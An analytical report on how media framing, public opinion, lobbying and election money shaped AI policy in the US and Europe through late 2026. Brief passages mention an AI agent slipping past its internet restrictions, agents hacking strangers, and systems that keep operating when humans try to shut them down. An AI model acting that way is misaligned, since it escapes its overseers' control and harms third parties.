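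Reuters Institute's *UK media coverage of artificial intelligence dominated by industry, and industry sources* found that a third of British articles about AI relied on industry sources, nearly twice as many as relied on academics. In *The New York Times*, 67% of the people quoted worked in commercial technology, according to Tech Policy Press' *Interrogating mainstream reporting on artificial intelligence*. Academics and campaigners appeared less often, usually as sceptics, which can make a widely shared concern sound like a minority opinion. But these counts are a poor measure of how much promotion readers see today, because by late 2026 the heads of Anthropic and OpenAI were giving some of the most prominent warnings.

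American and Canadian readers seem to get more cautionary stories about AI than readers in some other regions. For *The Many Morals of AI*, Piper and Pearman (2026) collected 8,924 articles about AI published between January 2022 and September 2024 by 12 English-language news organizations in North America, China, India and the Middle East. They used two language models to identify the moral of each story. North American articles were 15.1 percentage points more likely than the others to have a cautionary moral, such as one about risk or ethics.

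The gap in cautionary morals may have more to do with North American journalism than with AI. Piper and Pearman estimated that 33% of North American articles about AI were negative, compared with 41% of the same newspapers' articles on other subjects. When they adjusted for how negative the articles were, the gap shrank from 15.1 points to 5.0.

The adjustment probably goes too far, because articles that warn about AI are often negative as a result. The comparison with other subjects is more convincing, and it suggests that North American newspapers are negative in general but slightly less so about AI. English-language newspapers may also differ from what most people in China or the Middle East read.

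### What people think

Americans are more hopeful about AI in medicine than in most other areas. In a poll by the Annenberg Public Policy Center, 57% expected AI to have a positive impact on medical research and discoveries, but only 19% expected a positive impact on the economy and 5% on relations with China. Most respondents (65%) said the government had done too little to regulate AI, while 26% said it had done about the right amount and 8% said too much.

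A single poll can't show whether opinion is changing. To do that, a pollster has to put the same question to similar groups of people at different times. The same wording alone is not enough, as the Center for AI Safety's 2023 sentence about the risk of extinction shows. Kestin and Soares (2026), in *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*, report how three groups responded to it:

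| When | Who answered | Agreed that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority |
|---|---|---|
| July 2023 | 1,001 American voters | 70% |
| 2024 | 273 Harvard undergraduates | About 40% |
| March 2026 | 89 people about to hear a talk on the subject | 93% |

Each figure describes a different kind of person, as the middle column shows, so the differences between the figures don't show that the public lost interest in the danger and then became terrified of it.

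Evidence suggests that American voters are more worried about AI than experts are, though people often assume the reverse. *Local US officials' views on the impacts and governance of AI* (2025) cites a study in which voters and AI experts both favoured regulation, but voters thought that risks to society as a whole were more likely and would do more damage. "Experts" here means people who work on AI generally. Safety researchers are a small part of that group and may be more worried than the typical expert or voter.

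### Do extinction stories distract people from present harms?

Some critics think that warnings of extinction distract from the harm AI is already doing. *Big bang, low bar* quotes a *Nature* editorial that told people to "[s]top talking about tomorrow’s AI doomsday when AI poses risks today". Britain's House of Lords said that apocalyptic fears were exaggerated and must not distract policymakers from more immediate problems, according to *How could the United Nations Global Digital Compact prevent cultural imposition*.

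Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested whether warnings of existential risk distract people from AI's present harms. They ran three online experiments with 10,800 people between February and June 2024. Participants in the first and third were American, and those in the second were split between Americans and Britons. Some participants read five headlines, each with a short opening text, about AI as a threat to humanity. Others read about present harms such as bias and misinformation, or about AI's benefits, and a control group read nothing. The researchers had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines in the style of *The New York Times* to keep the quality of the writing the same across groups.

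Extinction headlines made people think AI was more capable of causing a catastrophe. On a five-point scale, the average answer rose by 0.28 in the first experiment and 0.25 in the third. A rise of 0.28 is equivalent to 28 in every 100 people moving up one point. In the first experiment, the headlines also raised concern about AI's capacity to cause present harms by 0.18, so they did not distract people from those harms.

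One result suggested that reading about extinction distracts people from present harms, but it was probably a fluke. In the second experiment, people who had read about extinction rated the impact of present harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale. The researchers had registered 69 hypotheses in advance across the three experiments, and with so many tests a few results will look meaningful by chance. After they corrected for this, the result narrowly missed the usual standard of statistical significance. In the third and largest experiment, the rating was 0.11 points higher among people who had read about extinction, a difference that could easily have been chance.

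The University of Zurich's *Current AI Risks More Alarming than Apocalyptic Future Scenarios* quotes Gilardi as saying that people are "much more worried" about present risks than about possible future catastrophes. People did rate the present harms as more likely, but they rated both kinds as about equally serious if they happened.

The experiments are good evidence that reading about extinction doesn't make people care less about bias or lost jobs. They are weaker evidence about the House of Lords' concern, which was about policymakers. A reader can worry about two things at once, but a parliamentary committee has limited time, so a day spent on superintelligence leaves less for faked videos. To test for that kind of distraction, researchers would have to study agendas, budgets and the space that newspapers give each subject.

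### An evening at Harvard

Kestin and Soares studied how people respond to a much longer argument. On 11 March 2026, about 180 people attended a Harvard event about the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Soares, who co-wrote the book and heads MIRI, spoke for 13 minutes. Kestin, a Harvard physicist, then questioned him and raised counterarguments for 35 minutes, and the audience asked questions for another 13.

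Before and after the event, people estimated the chance that AI would cause extinction or a similarly severe and permanent loss of human power if companies developed it largely unimpeded. Among the 89 people whose two answers the researchers could match, the median rose from about 50% to about 70%, while the average rose by 6 points. The median exaggerates the change because people chose from wide ranges, such as 40–60% and 60–80%, and it could only jump from one range to another. Twenty-nine people raised their estimates, six lowered them and 54 gave the same answer.

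People new to the subject changed their estimates the most. Of the 15 who had heard only a little about it, nine raised their estimates and none lowered them. Of the ten self-described experts, two lowered their estimates and none raised them. This difference makes sense, because people who already know an argument have less reason to change their minds when they hear it again, but ten experts are too few to show much.

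The event had no control group, such as a randomly chosen half of the audience who heard an unrelated lecture and answered the same questions. The surveys therefore can't show how much people's answers changed merely because they thought about the subject twice. Another 40 people answered only the first survey. If some of them left because they found Soares unconvincing, the answers from people who completed both surveys exaggerate his effect. The audience had also chosen to hear a talk with an alarming title, and Kestin and Soares acknowledge that people may have felt pressure to agree with the speaker. A similar event for people with no interest in AI might change their views more because the argument would be new to them, or less because they wouldn't want to hear it.

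### Safety or innovation, governments or firms?

For *Governing Artificial Intelligence*, Lundgren and Tallberg (2026) surveyed 14,239 people in seven countries in December 2025. Each person saw pairs of invented proposals for AI rules and chose one from each pair. One proposal might put safety first, let technology companies regulate themselves and apply in one country. The other might put innovation first, give governments the authority and apply internationally. The researchers combined these features at random, which let them work out how much each one affected the choice.

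Putting safety first made a proposal 12 points more likely to win. Since people chose one proposal from each pair, this means that safety-first proposals won about 56% of the time and innovation-first proposals about 44%. The preferences for governments over companies and for international over national rules were only about a quarter as large, and they varied more by country:

| Country | Safety or innovation? | Governments or companies? | International or national? |
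|---|---|---|---|
| Brazil | Safety | Companies, slightly | International |
| China | Leans towards safety, but may be chance | Governments | National |
| Germany | Safety | Governments | International |
| India | Safety, modestly | No clear preference | International |
| South Africa | Safety | No clear preference | International |
| United Kingdom | Safety | Governments | International |
| United States | Safety | Governments | No clear preference |

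These preferences varied with social position but not with left-right ideology. Respondents with high incomes, a lot of education and professional or managerial jobs cared less about putting safety first, though they preferred government authority more strongly. If politicians mostly come from this group, they may underestimate how much other voters care about safety.

Lundgren and Tallberg conclude that American policy fits public preferences worst of the major powers' approaches, even among Americans. They are probably right about the general direction, but the proposals in their study covered AI at work, in policing and in war, not the training of frontier models. It is also easy to favour safety when a proposal lists no drawbacks, and people might choose differently if the safer rule delayed a cancer drug by a year.

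### The race with China

The race with China is the White House's main argument against slowing down, so it would be useful to know how the argument does against a warning. The closest experiment is in a report of January 2019, GovAI's *AI policy and U.S.-China relations*. GovAI, a research group on AI policy, told all its American respondents that an AI arms race was beginning. Some of them then read one of three short news articles:

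- The first argued that America should invest heavily to stay ahead of China, and quoted a senior national security official.
- The second warned that the race could increase the risk of a catastrophic war, and quoted Elon Musk.
- The third gave the same warning about war, but quoted the physicist Stephen Hawking on using AI for the good of everyone.

Only the Musk article clearly changed people's views. It led to a 27% drop in agreement that America should invest more in military AI. The article about staying ahead had little effect, but everyone had already read that a race was beginning, so it may have added nothing new. Oddly, the Hawking article had no clear effect either, though it warned of the same war. The Musk article's effect may therefore have depended on his name, the exact wording or luck.

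In GovAI's experiment, people who wanted to cooperate with China were almost as likely as anyone else to want more military spending on AI. Many Americans didn't see the two as alternatives, although politicians presented them that way. However, the experiment is old, and its warning was about war rather than people losing control of AI.

More recent polls suggest that the race argument has limited appeal against safety rules. Change Research's *Voters Prioritize AI Safety (Even If It Means Falling Behind China)* reports that in April 2026 a majority of American voters preferred stricter AI rules even if the country might lose its lead as a result. In a June survey by Pew Research Center (2026), 22% of adults said it was not too or not at all important for America to lead the world in AI. A third were not sure whether America or China was ahead, according to Pew Research Center's *What Americans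 think about the global AI race* (2026).

Engagious' *AI message testing August 2026* (2026) found that some conservative men worried that nothing would make China regulate itself if America did. Most of them supported a binding international agreement. They accepted the premise of the race argument, but wanted to bind both countries rather than leave both unregulated.

### Agreeing, signing and voting

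*Why Artificial Intelligence is not a Salient Issue* (Battiston, Boffa and colleagues, 2026) compared what people said about AI with what they did, using a late 2024 survey of 11,418 people in the United States, Germany and Italy. Some respondents read an optimistic, pessimistic or balanced version of an invented political statement about AI and automation. The pessimistic version predicted fewer jobs and worse working conditions and promised to protect workers.

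Among people who read no statement, 64% wanted politicians to intervene. The optimistic statement reduced this share by 2.6 points, and the pessimistic one raised it by 6.7 points. Promotion can therefore also change people's views on policy, though here it had less effect than the warning. *Perceptions of Artificial Intelligence and Environmental Sustainability* (Brodeur, Cook and Valenta, 2025) reports a similar result from an experiment on 2,142 Americans, in which positive messages about AI's effect on the environment reduced support for regulation and increased support for subsidies.

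Battiston and colleagues also offered people a choice of three real online petitions. Almost 43% said they intended to sign one, but only about 3% of the sample did, even though the link was on their screen and signing took a few clicks. Reading the optimistic or balanced statement made people about 3 points less willing to sign any petition, and the pessimistic statement did not clearly make them more willing. The researchers think this may help to explain why politicians had said so little about AI.

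Even a large majority for AI regulation may have little effect on an election if few people in it treat AI as one of their main concerns. A woman may tell a pollster that she wants strict AI rules and then vote for a candidate who opposes them because she cares more about her rent. Her answer was honest, but the candidate has learned that he could oppose AI rules and still get her vote. The exit polls from November's midterms are closer to that choice than a survey about AI alone, because their respondents have just voted.

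### How long do the effects last?

In most of these experiments, people answered questions within minutes of reading the message, when a headline about extinction is still easy to remember. A month later, they may have forgotten it, enjoyed using a chatbot every day and heard a politician promise that AI will cure cancer. The studies don't report surveying the same people again later, so they can't show how much of each effect remained.

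Promotion and warnings may have some lasting effects on public opinion. GovAI suggested testing newspaper opinion pieces and cited *The Long-Lasting Effects of Newspaper Op-Eds on Public Opinion*, a study by Alexander Coppock and others. People may remember the reasons given in a full article after they have forgotten the headline. They also hear about AI repeatedly, which could sustain a small effect.

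The best evidence on how people respond to hearing both sides comes from Battiston and colleagues' balanced statement, which combined the hopes and fears from their optimistic and pessimistic statements. It raised support for political intervention by 4.0 points. The separate effects of the optimistic and pessimistic statements add up to 4.1 points, so people seem to have weighed the two messages almost independently. The close match may be a coincidence, and the evidence comes from a single calm statement about jobs.

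In a real campaign, the two messages come from rivals who attack each other's honesty, and one side may be able to pay for far more advertising. People may listen only to the side they already trust, or give up on the subject because the experts disagree. Researchers could test this by having participants hear a company promise cures and a safety researcher warn about losing control, varying who speaks first and how often, and questioning participants again a month later.

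## Election money, lobbying and the making of AI law

Public opinion about AI can become law only through politicians, who also hear from lobbyists, donors and one another. No one can rerun a vote without lobbyists to measure their influence, but one can compare drafts of a bill, or similar bills from different years, to see what changed. If a governor vetoes a strict bill and signs a milder one a year later, the requirements missing from the second bill are probably the ones he objected to, even if he gave other reasons for the veto.

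### California's two bills

In 2024 California's legislature overwhelmingly passed SB 1047, a bill by the Democratic state senator Scott Wiener (Michigan Public, 2024). Engadget's *California Gov. Newsom vetoes bill SB 1047* puts the bill's threshold for covered models at 10^26 arithmetic operations in training. According to West Hawaii Today's *Gavin Newsom vetoes California’s contentious AI safety bill* (2024), the bill applied only to companies that spent more than $100 million training a large model or $10 million adapting one.

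The bill, as quoted by Digital Trends, would have required a developer to have "the capability to promptly enact a full shutdown" and "a written and separate safety and security protocol" before training began. The developer would also have had to send its safety plans to the state attorney general. The Los Angeles Times' *Gov. Gavin Newsom vetoes AI safety bill opposed by Silicon Valley* (2024) explains that the attorney general could have held the developer liable if a model it controlled caused harm or an imminent threat to public safety.

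Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio supported the bill. OpenAI, Google, Meta and the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz opposed it. Anthropic thought the benefits of the amended bill probably outweighed the costs, but still found parts of it "concerning or ambiguous".

Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047 in September 2024. He wrote in his *SB 1047 Veto Message* (Office of the Governor of California, 2024) that a law aimed only at the largest models could give people "a false sense of security about controlling this fast-moving technology", because smaller, specialized models might be just as dangerous. He also objected that strict standards would apply to "even the most basic functions" of a large system, according to The Decoder's *Newsom rejects California's AI bill, says it gives false sense of security*. He said a state law might be warranted but "must be based on empirical evidence and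 science", Legal Dive reported. Wiener replied that the companies now faced no binding restrictions from American policymakers.

A year later Newsom signed SB 53, also by Wiener. It uses the same threshold of 10^26 operations and puts its heaviest duties on developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. It therefore leaves out small models too, so Newsom's objection about size can't have been decisive.

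SB 53 requires large developers to "write, implement, comply with, and clearly and conspicuously publish" a safety framework. They must also report serious incidents and may not punish whistleblowers. The maximum fine is $1 million per violation, which is 0.2% of annual revenue for the smallest company with the full set of duties. The law has no shutdown requirement and doesn't make developers liable for the harm their models cause.

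This could reflect lobbying by the companies that had opposed SB 1047, or the expert advice Newsom sought after vetoing it. He asked a group of academics, including the AI researcher Fei-Fei Li, to study the risks of leading models, and in its 2025 report the group favoured transparency, much as SB 53 does. Newsom also had the state's economy to think about, and Digital Trends notes that he counted 32 of the top 50 AI companies in California. Because the experts and most of the industry both preferred disclosure to liability, the text of SB 53 can't show whose advice he took.

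The passage of SB 53 shows that researchers' warnings mattered to some extent. The law addresses catastrophic risks from frontier models, a subject few legislators had considered before researchers began to talk about it. Lobbying probably helped weaken the law but didn't prevent it from passing.

### New York's amendment

New York's RAISE Act followed a similar course, but the governor changed the bill instead of vetoing it. Alex Bores, a Democratic state assemblyman, co-wrote the bill. The version the legislature passed in June 2025 barred large developers from deploying a frontier model if doing so would create an unreasonable risk of critical harm. It set fines of up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones.

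Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act that December after legislators agreed to amend it. The amended act drops the ban on unreasonably risky releases, cuts the maximum fines to $1 million and $3 million, and takes much of its wording from California's SB 53. Its reporting rule remains stricter than California's, giving developers 72 hours rather than 15 days to report a safety incident. The act takes effect on 1 January 2027.

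Industry groups had lobbied Hochul against the original version, and the ban and the fines were the parts that could hurt companies most. That is fairly good evidence that lobbying weakened the act. But Hochul also had a reason to copy California that was unrelated to pleasing companies. Similar state laws are easier to obey and defend, and President Trump had signed an order attacking state AI laws only days earlier.

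### The Senate's 99–1 vote

In May 2025 the House of Representatives passed a budget bill that would have barred states for ten years from enforcing most laws "limiting, restricting, or otherwise regulating" AI models. The Senate removed this ban from the bill on 1 July by 99 votes to 1, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026).

The Senate was less united than the vote count suggests. Marsha Blackburn, a Republican from Tennessee, negotiated a five-year version of the ban with Ted Cruz, its main supporter, but then abandoned the compromise. After it failed, Cruz also voted to remove the ban. The contest was over a handful of Republicans whose votes the bill needed.

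Blackburn said she was concerned about children's safety online and AI copying musicians' voices. Many Republican governors objected to the federal government overriding state laws. Some safety researchers and Dario Amodei also opposed the ban, but people who had never worried about superintelligence had plenty of reasons to vote against it. The vote is therefore much stronger evidence of support in Congress for states' rights and child safety than of the influence of warnings about losing control of AI.

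### Pressure on the states

The administration then tried to get a similar result without Congress. Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) describes a December 2025 executive order that created a Justice Department task force whose "sole responsibility" is to challenge state AI laws. The order also denied some federal broadband money to states with "onerous" AI laws. Alan Butler, head of the Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), argues that a president has no authority to eliminate state laws.

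Pressure can change a law without a court ever deciding whether Butler is right. Three states show how differently it worked:

- *Colorado.* Elon Musk's xAI and the Justice Department both sued over the state's 2024 AI Act. In May 2026, before any court had ruled, Governor Jared Polis signed a replacement based mainly on giving people notice. EPIC said it removed "many important safety and testing requirements". Polis had expressed doubts about the original when he signed it, so he may have wanted a weaker law anyway.
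- *Utah.* A Republican legislator, Doug Fiefia, proposed that large developers publish safety plans and report incidents within 15 days. The White House wrote to the leader of the state senate that the bill was "unfixable", and it died there after clearing a House committee without dissent, according to Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026).
- *Connecticut.* The Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA), a trade group for technology companies, asked the governor to veto a broad AI law. He signed it.

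Utah is the clearest case because the bill was popular until the letter arrived. But Fiefia still beat a sitting state senator in a Republican primary in June, with 69.5% of the vote, and he plans to bring the bill back.

### Europe's delay

The European Union also retreated in 2026, by delaying its AI Act's strict duties on "high-risk" systems, such as software that helps decide who gets a job or a loan. Most of these duties were due to apply from August 2026. An amending law that took effect on 27 July moved them to 2 December 2027, and moved the duties for AI built into regulated products to 2 August 2028, according to The National Law Review.

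In 2025, dozens of large European companies had asked for a two-year pause. The European Commission correctly said that the technical standards needed for compliance were late, which would have caused trouble even without lobbying. Both the lobbying and the late standards favored a delay, so its length of 12 to 16 months doesn't show which mattered more.

The delay is weak evidence that Europe stopped listening to safety researchers. It didn't suspend the Act's separate rules for the most capable general-purpose models, the models those researchers worry about most. The same amending law added bans on AI-generated intimate imagery and child sexual abuse material.

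### Two networks of political money

By the US midterm elections on 3 November 2026, two networks of super PACs were spending heavily to influence AI policy. A super PAC may raise and spend unlimited sums if it doesn't coordinate with a candidate. One network, Leading the Future, wants light regulation and a single national rulebook, while the other, Public First, wants stronger safeguards. Both have backed Democrats and Republicans.

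| | Leading the Future | Public First |
|---|---|---|
| Leading donors | Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz ($25 million each), Greg Brockman of OpenAI ($25 million) | AI safety advocates, including Dario Amodei ($1 million) |
| Spending on the midterms | At least $54 million | More than $63 million, by its own count |
| Candidates backed for Congress | 48 | 17 |
| Elected | 41, with two races undecided at the time | 10 |

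The spending and results come from a Bloomberg article that NDTV Profit published. *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026) reports that Anthropic gave millions of dollars to a non-profit associated with Public First, on the condition that it not be spent on elections. Amodei's $1 million came from him personally.

Other totals for AI money are lower because they cover less. Sledge's figure of $50.7 million, from federal election filings, covers only the two networks' spending on primaries. *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026) puts the total for AI super PACs at $79 million across 68 House and Senate seats, citing a tracker run by the writer Molly White. The two networks' own totals add up to at least $117 million.

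Filings that list money spent for or against federal candidates leave out spending on state races, such as the more than $2 million Leading the Future spent on the Florida governor's race. They also leave out staff and other running costs. Nobody has published a full reconciliation of the two figures, so the $79 million is the better guide to spending on House and Senate races, and the larger figure is best read as a claim about everything the networks did.

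Pledges are an even worse guide. Leading the Future once announced it had $140 million committed, but Brockman dropped a planned second gift of $25 million after OpenAI employees objected. The group finished the election with just over $20 million in the bank.

### Why win rates mislead

Leading the Future's candidates won 85% of the time and Public First's won 59%. The difference could come entirely from which races each group chose, rather than from how effective its support was.

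Leading the Future backed 48 candidates, of whom 41 won, and Public First backed 17, of whom 10 won. These totals could be expected even if the money had no effect. If each group backed 14 candidates in toss-up races, each could expect seven wins. Backing another 34 candidates who couldn't lose would bring Leading the Future to 41 wins, and backing another three would bring Public First to 10.

The exact mix of races isn't known, but many of Leading the Future's candidates held safe seats. Sledge calculated in late October that only 5% of the AI networks' direct spending had gone to contested general-election races. Backing a near-certain winner may earn a donor gratitude or at least a meeting, but the victory doesn't show whether the money won votes.

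White (2026), in *Crypto and AI's $250 million election goes sideways*, looked separately at competitive races and got a very different result. The side that crypto and AI super PACs backed had lost nine of the twelve races called by the next morning. But her figures combine the two industries, and about $64 million of the $74.7 million on the losing side was crypto money in a single race, the Ohio Senate election. The figures are evidence that money often fails to win a close election, but much weaker evidence about AI money in particular.

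Even a count of races can overstate a donor's success. White's *Election results* reports that the combined industries met their goals in the primaries for 80 of 88 seats, or 91%. Only 72% of the money went to the winning side, because the losses included some of the most expensive contests.

Backing a winning candidate also doesn't guarantee that funders get the policy they want. Byron Donalds, whom Leading the Future helped in Florida, supported state AI regulation that the group's funders oppose. Ben McAdams of Utah, one of the group's main beneficiaries, said he wanted "federal guardrails".

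### The Bores primary

The most expensive fight between the networks was over Alex Bores, the co-author of the RAISE Act, who ran for Congress in Manhattan. Leading the Future spent more than $8.1 million to defeat him in the June Democratic primary, and Public First spent about $15 million to support him, according to Stan. Bores finished second.

The losing candidate's supporters outspent his opponents by almost two to one, so money alone doesn't explain his defeat. The attacks on him may have been more effective than the adverts in his favour, or voters may have preferred the winner, Micah Lasher, for reasons unrelated to AI. We can't tell which from the budgets alone.

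Lasher also campaigned on AI safety, so Leading the Future kept one prominent regulator out of Congress without replacing him with an opponent of regulation. If its aim was to frighten other legislators, it may still have succeeded, because few would want to face $8 million of hostile advertising.

However, the campaign against Bores also mobilized safety advocates and led to the protest inside OpenAI that preceded Brockman's withdrawal. Ron Conway, the super PAC's only named Democratic funder, distanced himself from it in October.

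### South Carolina and the national swing

In the last weeks of the campaign, a super PAC closely linked to Leading the Future spent $4.8 million on Darline Graham, a Republican senator from South Carolina. Miller, Dahlkamp and Wendler (2026) report in *Dems made Big Tech a foil* that the money came through two campaign arms. Bloomberg and White put the total at about $4.1 million. Graham's Democratic opponent, Annie Andrews, called her "Data Center Darline" and won in a state Trump had carried by 18 points two years earlier.

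Brad Carson, a co-founder of Public First, said the result showed that "being pro-data center can't help you". It may not have helped her, but Democrats did well nearly everywhere that night, winning Senate races in Texas, Iowa and Kansas. AI groups had spent only $81,000 on the losing Republican in Kansas, so Republicans could lose without heavy AI spending.

Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026), in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, report a Democratic majority of at least 259–173 in the House and one of 56–44 in the Senate. This large swing had several causes. The Straits Times' *US midterms* notes that the president's party usually loses seats in a midterm and that voters were angry about the cost of living and the war in Iran.

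To isolate AI's effect as an election issue, researchers would have to compare the swing in races where it was a major issue with the swing in similar races where it wasn't. If Democrats gained ten points in the first group and nine in the second, for example, the estimated effect of AI would be about one point. That estimate would leave out any effect the issue had on votes nationwide, since it would appear in both groups.

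Politicians may act before such a study is done. Alex Jacquez of the progressive group Groundwork Collective expects members of Congress to fear upsetting voters over AI more than they fear pro-AI spending. If he is right, the election could change policy even if the issue decided very few races.

### What the exit polls can show

In an NBC exit poll, two-thirds of voters said AI would do society more harm than good. Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) cites an exit poll in which 56% called AI and data centres a "crucial or major factor" in their vote for Congress.

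This is a big change from an issue that voters mention to pollsters and then forget. But the 56% doesn't mean that AI decided most people's votes, because a voter can call several issues major factors. The question also combined AI with data centres, and someone who voted against a data centre because of its size, noise or effect on electricity bills may have no opinion about superintelligence.

The local ballot measures are clearer evidence of public opinion, because voters decided a single question in each. Voters rejected data centres in 40 of 41 measures, according to Stan. However, these votes concerned where companies may build, not what they may train.

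Some of the industry's allies drew a wider lesson. Greta Joynes, a Republican lobbyist, told Politico that the argument about beating China "did not resonate at all" in places where it needed to. This was her professional judgment about political messaging, not the result of a test, but she had little reason to favor the other side.

### The White House accord

Trump and six companies (Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI) signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence on 29 September 2026, five weeks before the election. According to the Associated Press, the accord covers internal controls, an outside auditor and a committee of each company's board. It is voluntary, and no court can enforce it.

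Trump's position did change, since two weeks earlier he had said that the only guardrail AI needed was a good president. Amodei's call for slower development on 12 September could explain the change, as could the OpenAI agent that slipped past its internet restrictions on 20 September, or the approaching election. These events came so close together that their timing doesn't make any one explanation more likely.

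The accord includes outside auditors, which safety researchers had wanted for years, but no penalties, which the companies would have disliked most. A company that doesn't like its auditor's report can leave the accord without breaking any law.

### Chip controls in the defence bill

By December, the AI restrictions closest to becoming federal law concerned chips, not models. Congress passes a defence authorization act every year, so legislators try to attach other measures to it. In Eastland, in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales*, people familiar with the talks say that the Senate Banking Committee's chairman, Tim Scott, gave the last approval needed to include three bills:

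- The AI Overwatch Act would stop sales to China of chips as capable as Nvidia's Blackwell for at least 18 months. It would also restrict Chinese companies' remote use of advanced chips in other countries.
- The Chip Security Act would require exported chips to have location tracking or another check on where they end up.
- The Match Act would further restrict sales to China of the machines that make advanced chips.

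Congress had not released the final text by 4 December, and both chambers still had to pass it. Earlier drafts differed; Lau and colleagues describe a version of the AI Overwatch Act with a permanent ban.

A year earlier, Nvidia led a successful effort to remove a similar measure, the Gain AI Act, from the defence bill. Senator Jim Banks, who wrote the act, says the company spent $5 million and hired dozens of lobbyists. The White House sided with Nvidia. This is one of the clearest examples of lobbying changing an AI measure, though the $5 million figure comes from an angry opponent of the company.

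Comparing the two years suggests that a scandal and new disclosures about chip exports can overcome such lobbying. In November 2026 Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, resigned after admitting an affair with a woman whom US officials suspected of working for Chinese intelligence. The board reinstated him 11 days later, after Trump intervened. Senators from both parties became much more hostile to the company. Newly released records also showed that the Commerce Department had approved nearly 880,000 Nvidia and AMD chips for Chinese buyers, though none had shipped by May.

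The AI Overwatch Act already had support, so the scandal wasn't the only cause. The House Foreign Affairs Committee had voted 42–2 for the bill in January (Kasanmascheff, 2026, *US Congress Eyes Defense Bill to Curb AI Chip Exports to China*). The scandal probably weakened the company best able to stop it.

These bills would restrain the most valuable company in the AI industry, but they fit the argument that America must stay ahead of China at least as well as they fit safety warnings. They would not require any American laboratory to test or slow down anything.

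### The FRONTIER Act

The leading federal bill on model safety is the FRONTIER Act, which the Republican Jay Obernolte and the Democrat Lori Trahan introduced in July 2026. It would require developers that train models with more than 10^26 operations to report incidents and undergo independent audits. According to Crowell & Moring, the commerce secretary could also suspend the development or internal use of a model that "presents an imminent catastrophic risk". SB 53 and the RAISE Act contain no such power.

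The main dispute is over preemption, or how far the federal law would override state laws. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) describes an earlier draft, which Obernolte and Trahan worked on together, that would have overridden state AI laws for three years. That June, 203 state legislators from 42 states signed a letter against overriding state laws in this way. The July bill was narrower. Section 9(b) would stop states from imposing "new substantive obligations" on developers in risk transparency, audits and incident reporting.

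On 19 November, 16 days after the election, Trahan published an outline that would replace this ceiling with a floor, letting states keep stricter rules. If the federal law gave companies five days to report an incident, it would override both New York's 72-hour rule and California's 15-day rule under a ceiling, but only California's under a floor, because New York's is stricter.

Trahan's outline would also place assessors, who could see internal models and talk to staff, at companies that had spent at least $5 billion on AI development in three years. They would be much like the embedded evaluators in Amodei's proposals. Companies would choose their assessors at first, but the Commerce Department would choose them once enough licensed assessors were available. This would partly solve METR's problem of needing an invitation.

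Lau and colleagues report that Obernolte had not agreed to the changes by the end of November, and Trahan may go ahead without him. She can do so most likely because Democrats will control the House from January. In this case the election changed the text of a bill, or at least of an outline, within three weeks by shifting the balance of seats. AI was probably a small part of what caused the national swing behind that shift.

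The technology industry has a reasonable argument for a single rule. At a panel on 1 December, Matt Schruers, who heads the CCIA, complained that states may define AI products differently, and that some online-safety laws require companies to verify users' ages while others limit the data they can use to do so. He said such conflicts cost small businesses the most (Keith, 2026, *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*). But the FRONTIER Act, SB 53 and the RAISE Act all exempt small developers, so the argument is much stronger against other state laws.

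The CCIA also estimates that preemption would save the federal government about $600 billion through 2035. About $561 billion of this is extra tax revenue that its economist expects from faster AI adoption. If the rules that preemption removed had little effect on adoption, more than nine-tenths of the saving would disappear.

Fiefia replied on the same panel that states can respond to new dangers while Congress argues. "Three years is a lifetime in AI," he said. Butler wanted Congress to match the strongest state protections, so that people would lose little under a national standard.

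### Bills that followed the break-ins

Several other bills respond to incidents like the one in July. Republican Josh Hawley and Democrat Chris Murphy sponsored the AI Agent Accountability Act, which would let victims sue the developers and operators of agents that hack them. Trahan has a similar bill. The Stop Rogue AI Act would have a federal agency write standards for using agents securely. Representative Ted Lieu plans a bill that would require companies to be able to shut their systems down, a requirement similar to one in a bill that Newsom vetoed in 2024.

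The definition of superintelligence in the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act is problematic. Its criteria include the ability to accelerate AI research and to enter secured systems without authorization, and some existing models arguably do both. If those two criteria were enough, the bill would already apply to products on the market. If a system had to meet every criterion, including continuing to operate when a human tries to shut it down, the bill might not apply to anything until very late in AI's development.

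### How much did each influence matter?

Incidents seem to have had the clearest effect on what legislators propose. In 2026, at least two members of Congress wrote bills about AI agents that hack strangers. Such bills would have looked odd in 2024. None of them had become law by early December.

The influence of public opinion is harder to separate from that of the warnings because both changed at once. In *Local US officials' views on the impacts and governance of AI*, support for government regulation of AI rose from 56% of local elected officials in spring 2022 to 74% a year later, and from 43% to 68% among Republicans. ChatGPT and the letter calling for a pause both came out in between, so the officials could have been reacting to the product, the warnings or their own voters.

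Researchers' warnings had the most influence on the frontier AI laws in California and New York, which address the dangers researchers had described. But *Regulating AI* (Migineishvili, Thakur and colleagues, 2026) found that reports from 18 state committees on AI discussed benefits more than risks, which they often treated briefly. Committees may be set up partly to find uses for AI, so this emphasis doesn't prove that their members dismissed the dangers. It does suggest that the warnings influenced a few laws without changing how most states thought about AI.

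Money and organized lobbying were more successful at weakening or stopping measures than at electing candidates. The strongest evidence is the Gain AI Act, followed by the changes to the RAISE Act. AI money on either side has had little apparent effect in close elections.

Leading the Future is still in a better position than its results suggest. Its spokesman, Jesse Hunt, noted after the election that AI regulation needs 60 votes in the Senate. Democrats will have 56, so they need at least four Republicans, and 11 if Trump vetoes the bill. Opponents of a strict law need only 41 senators to block it.
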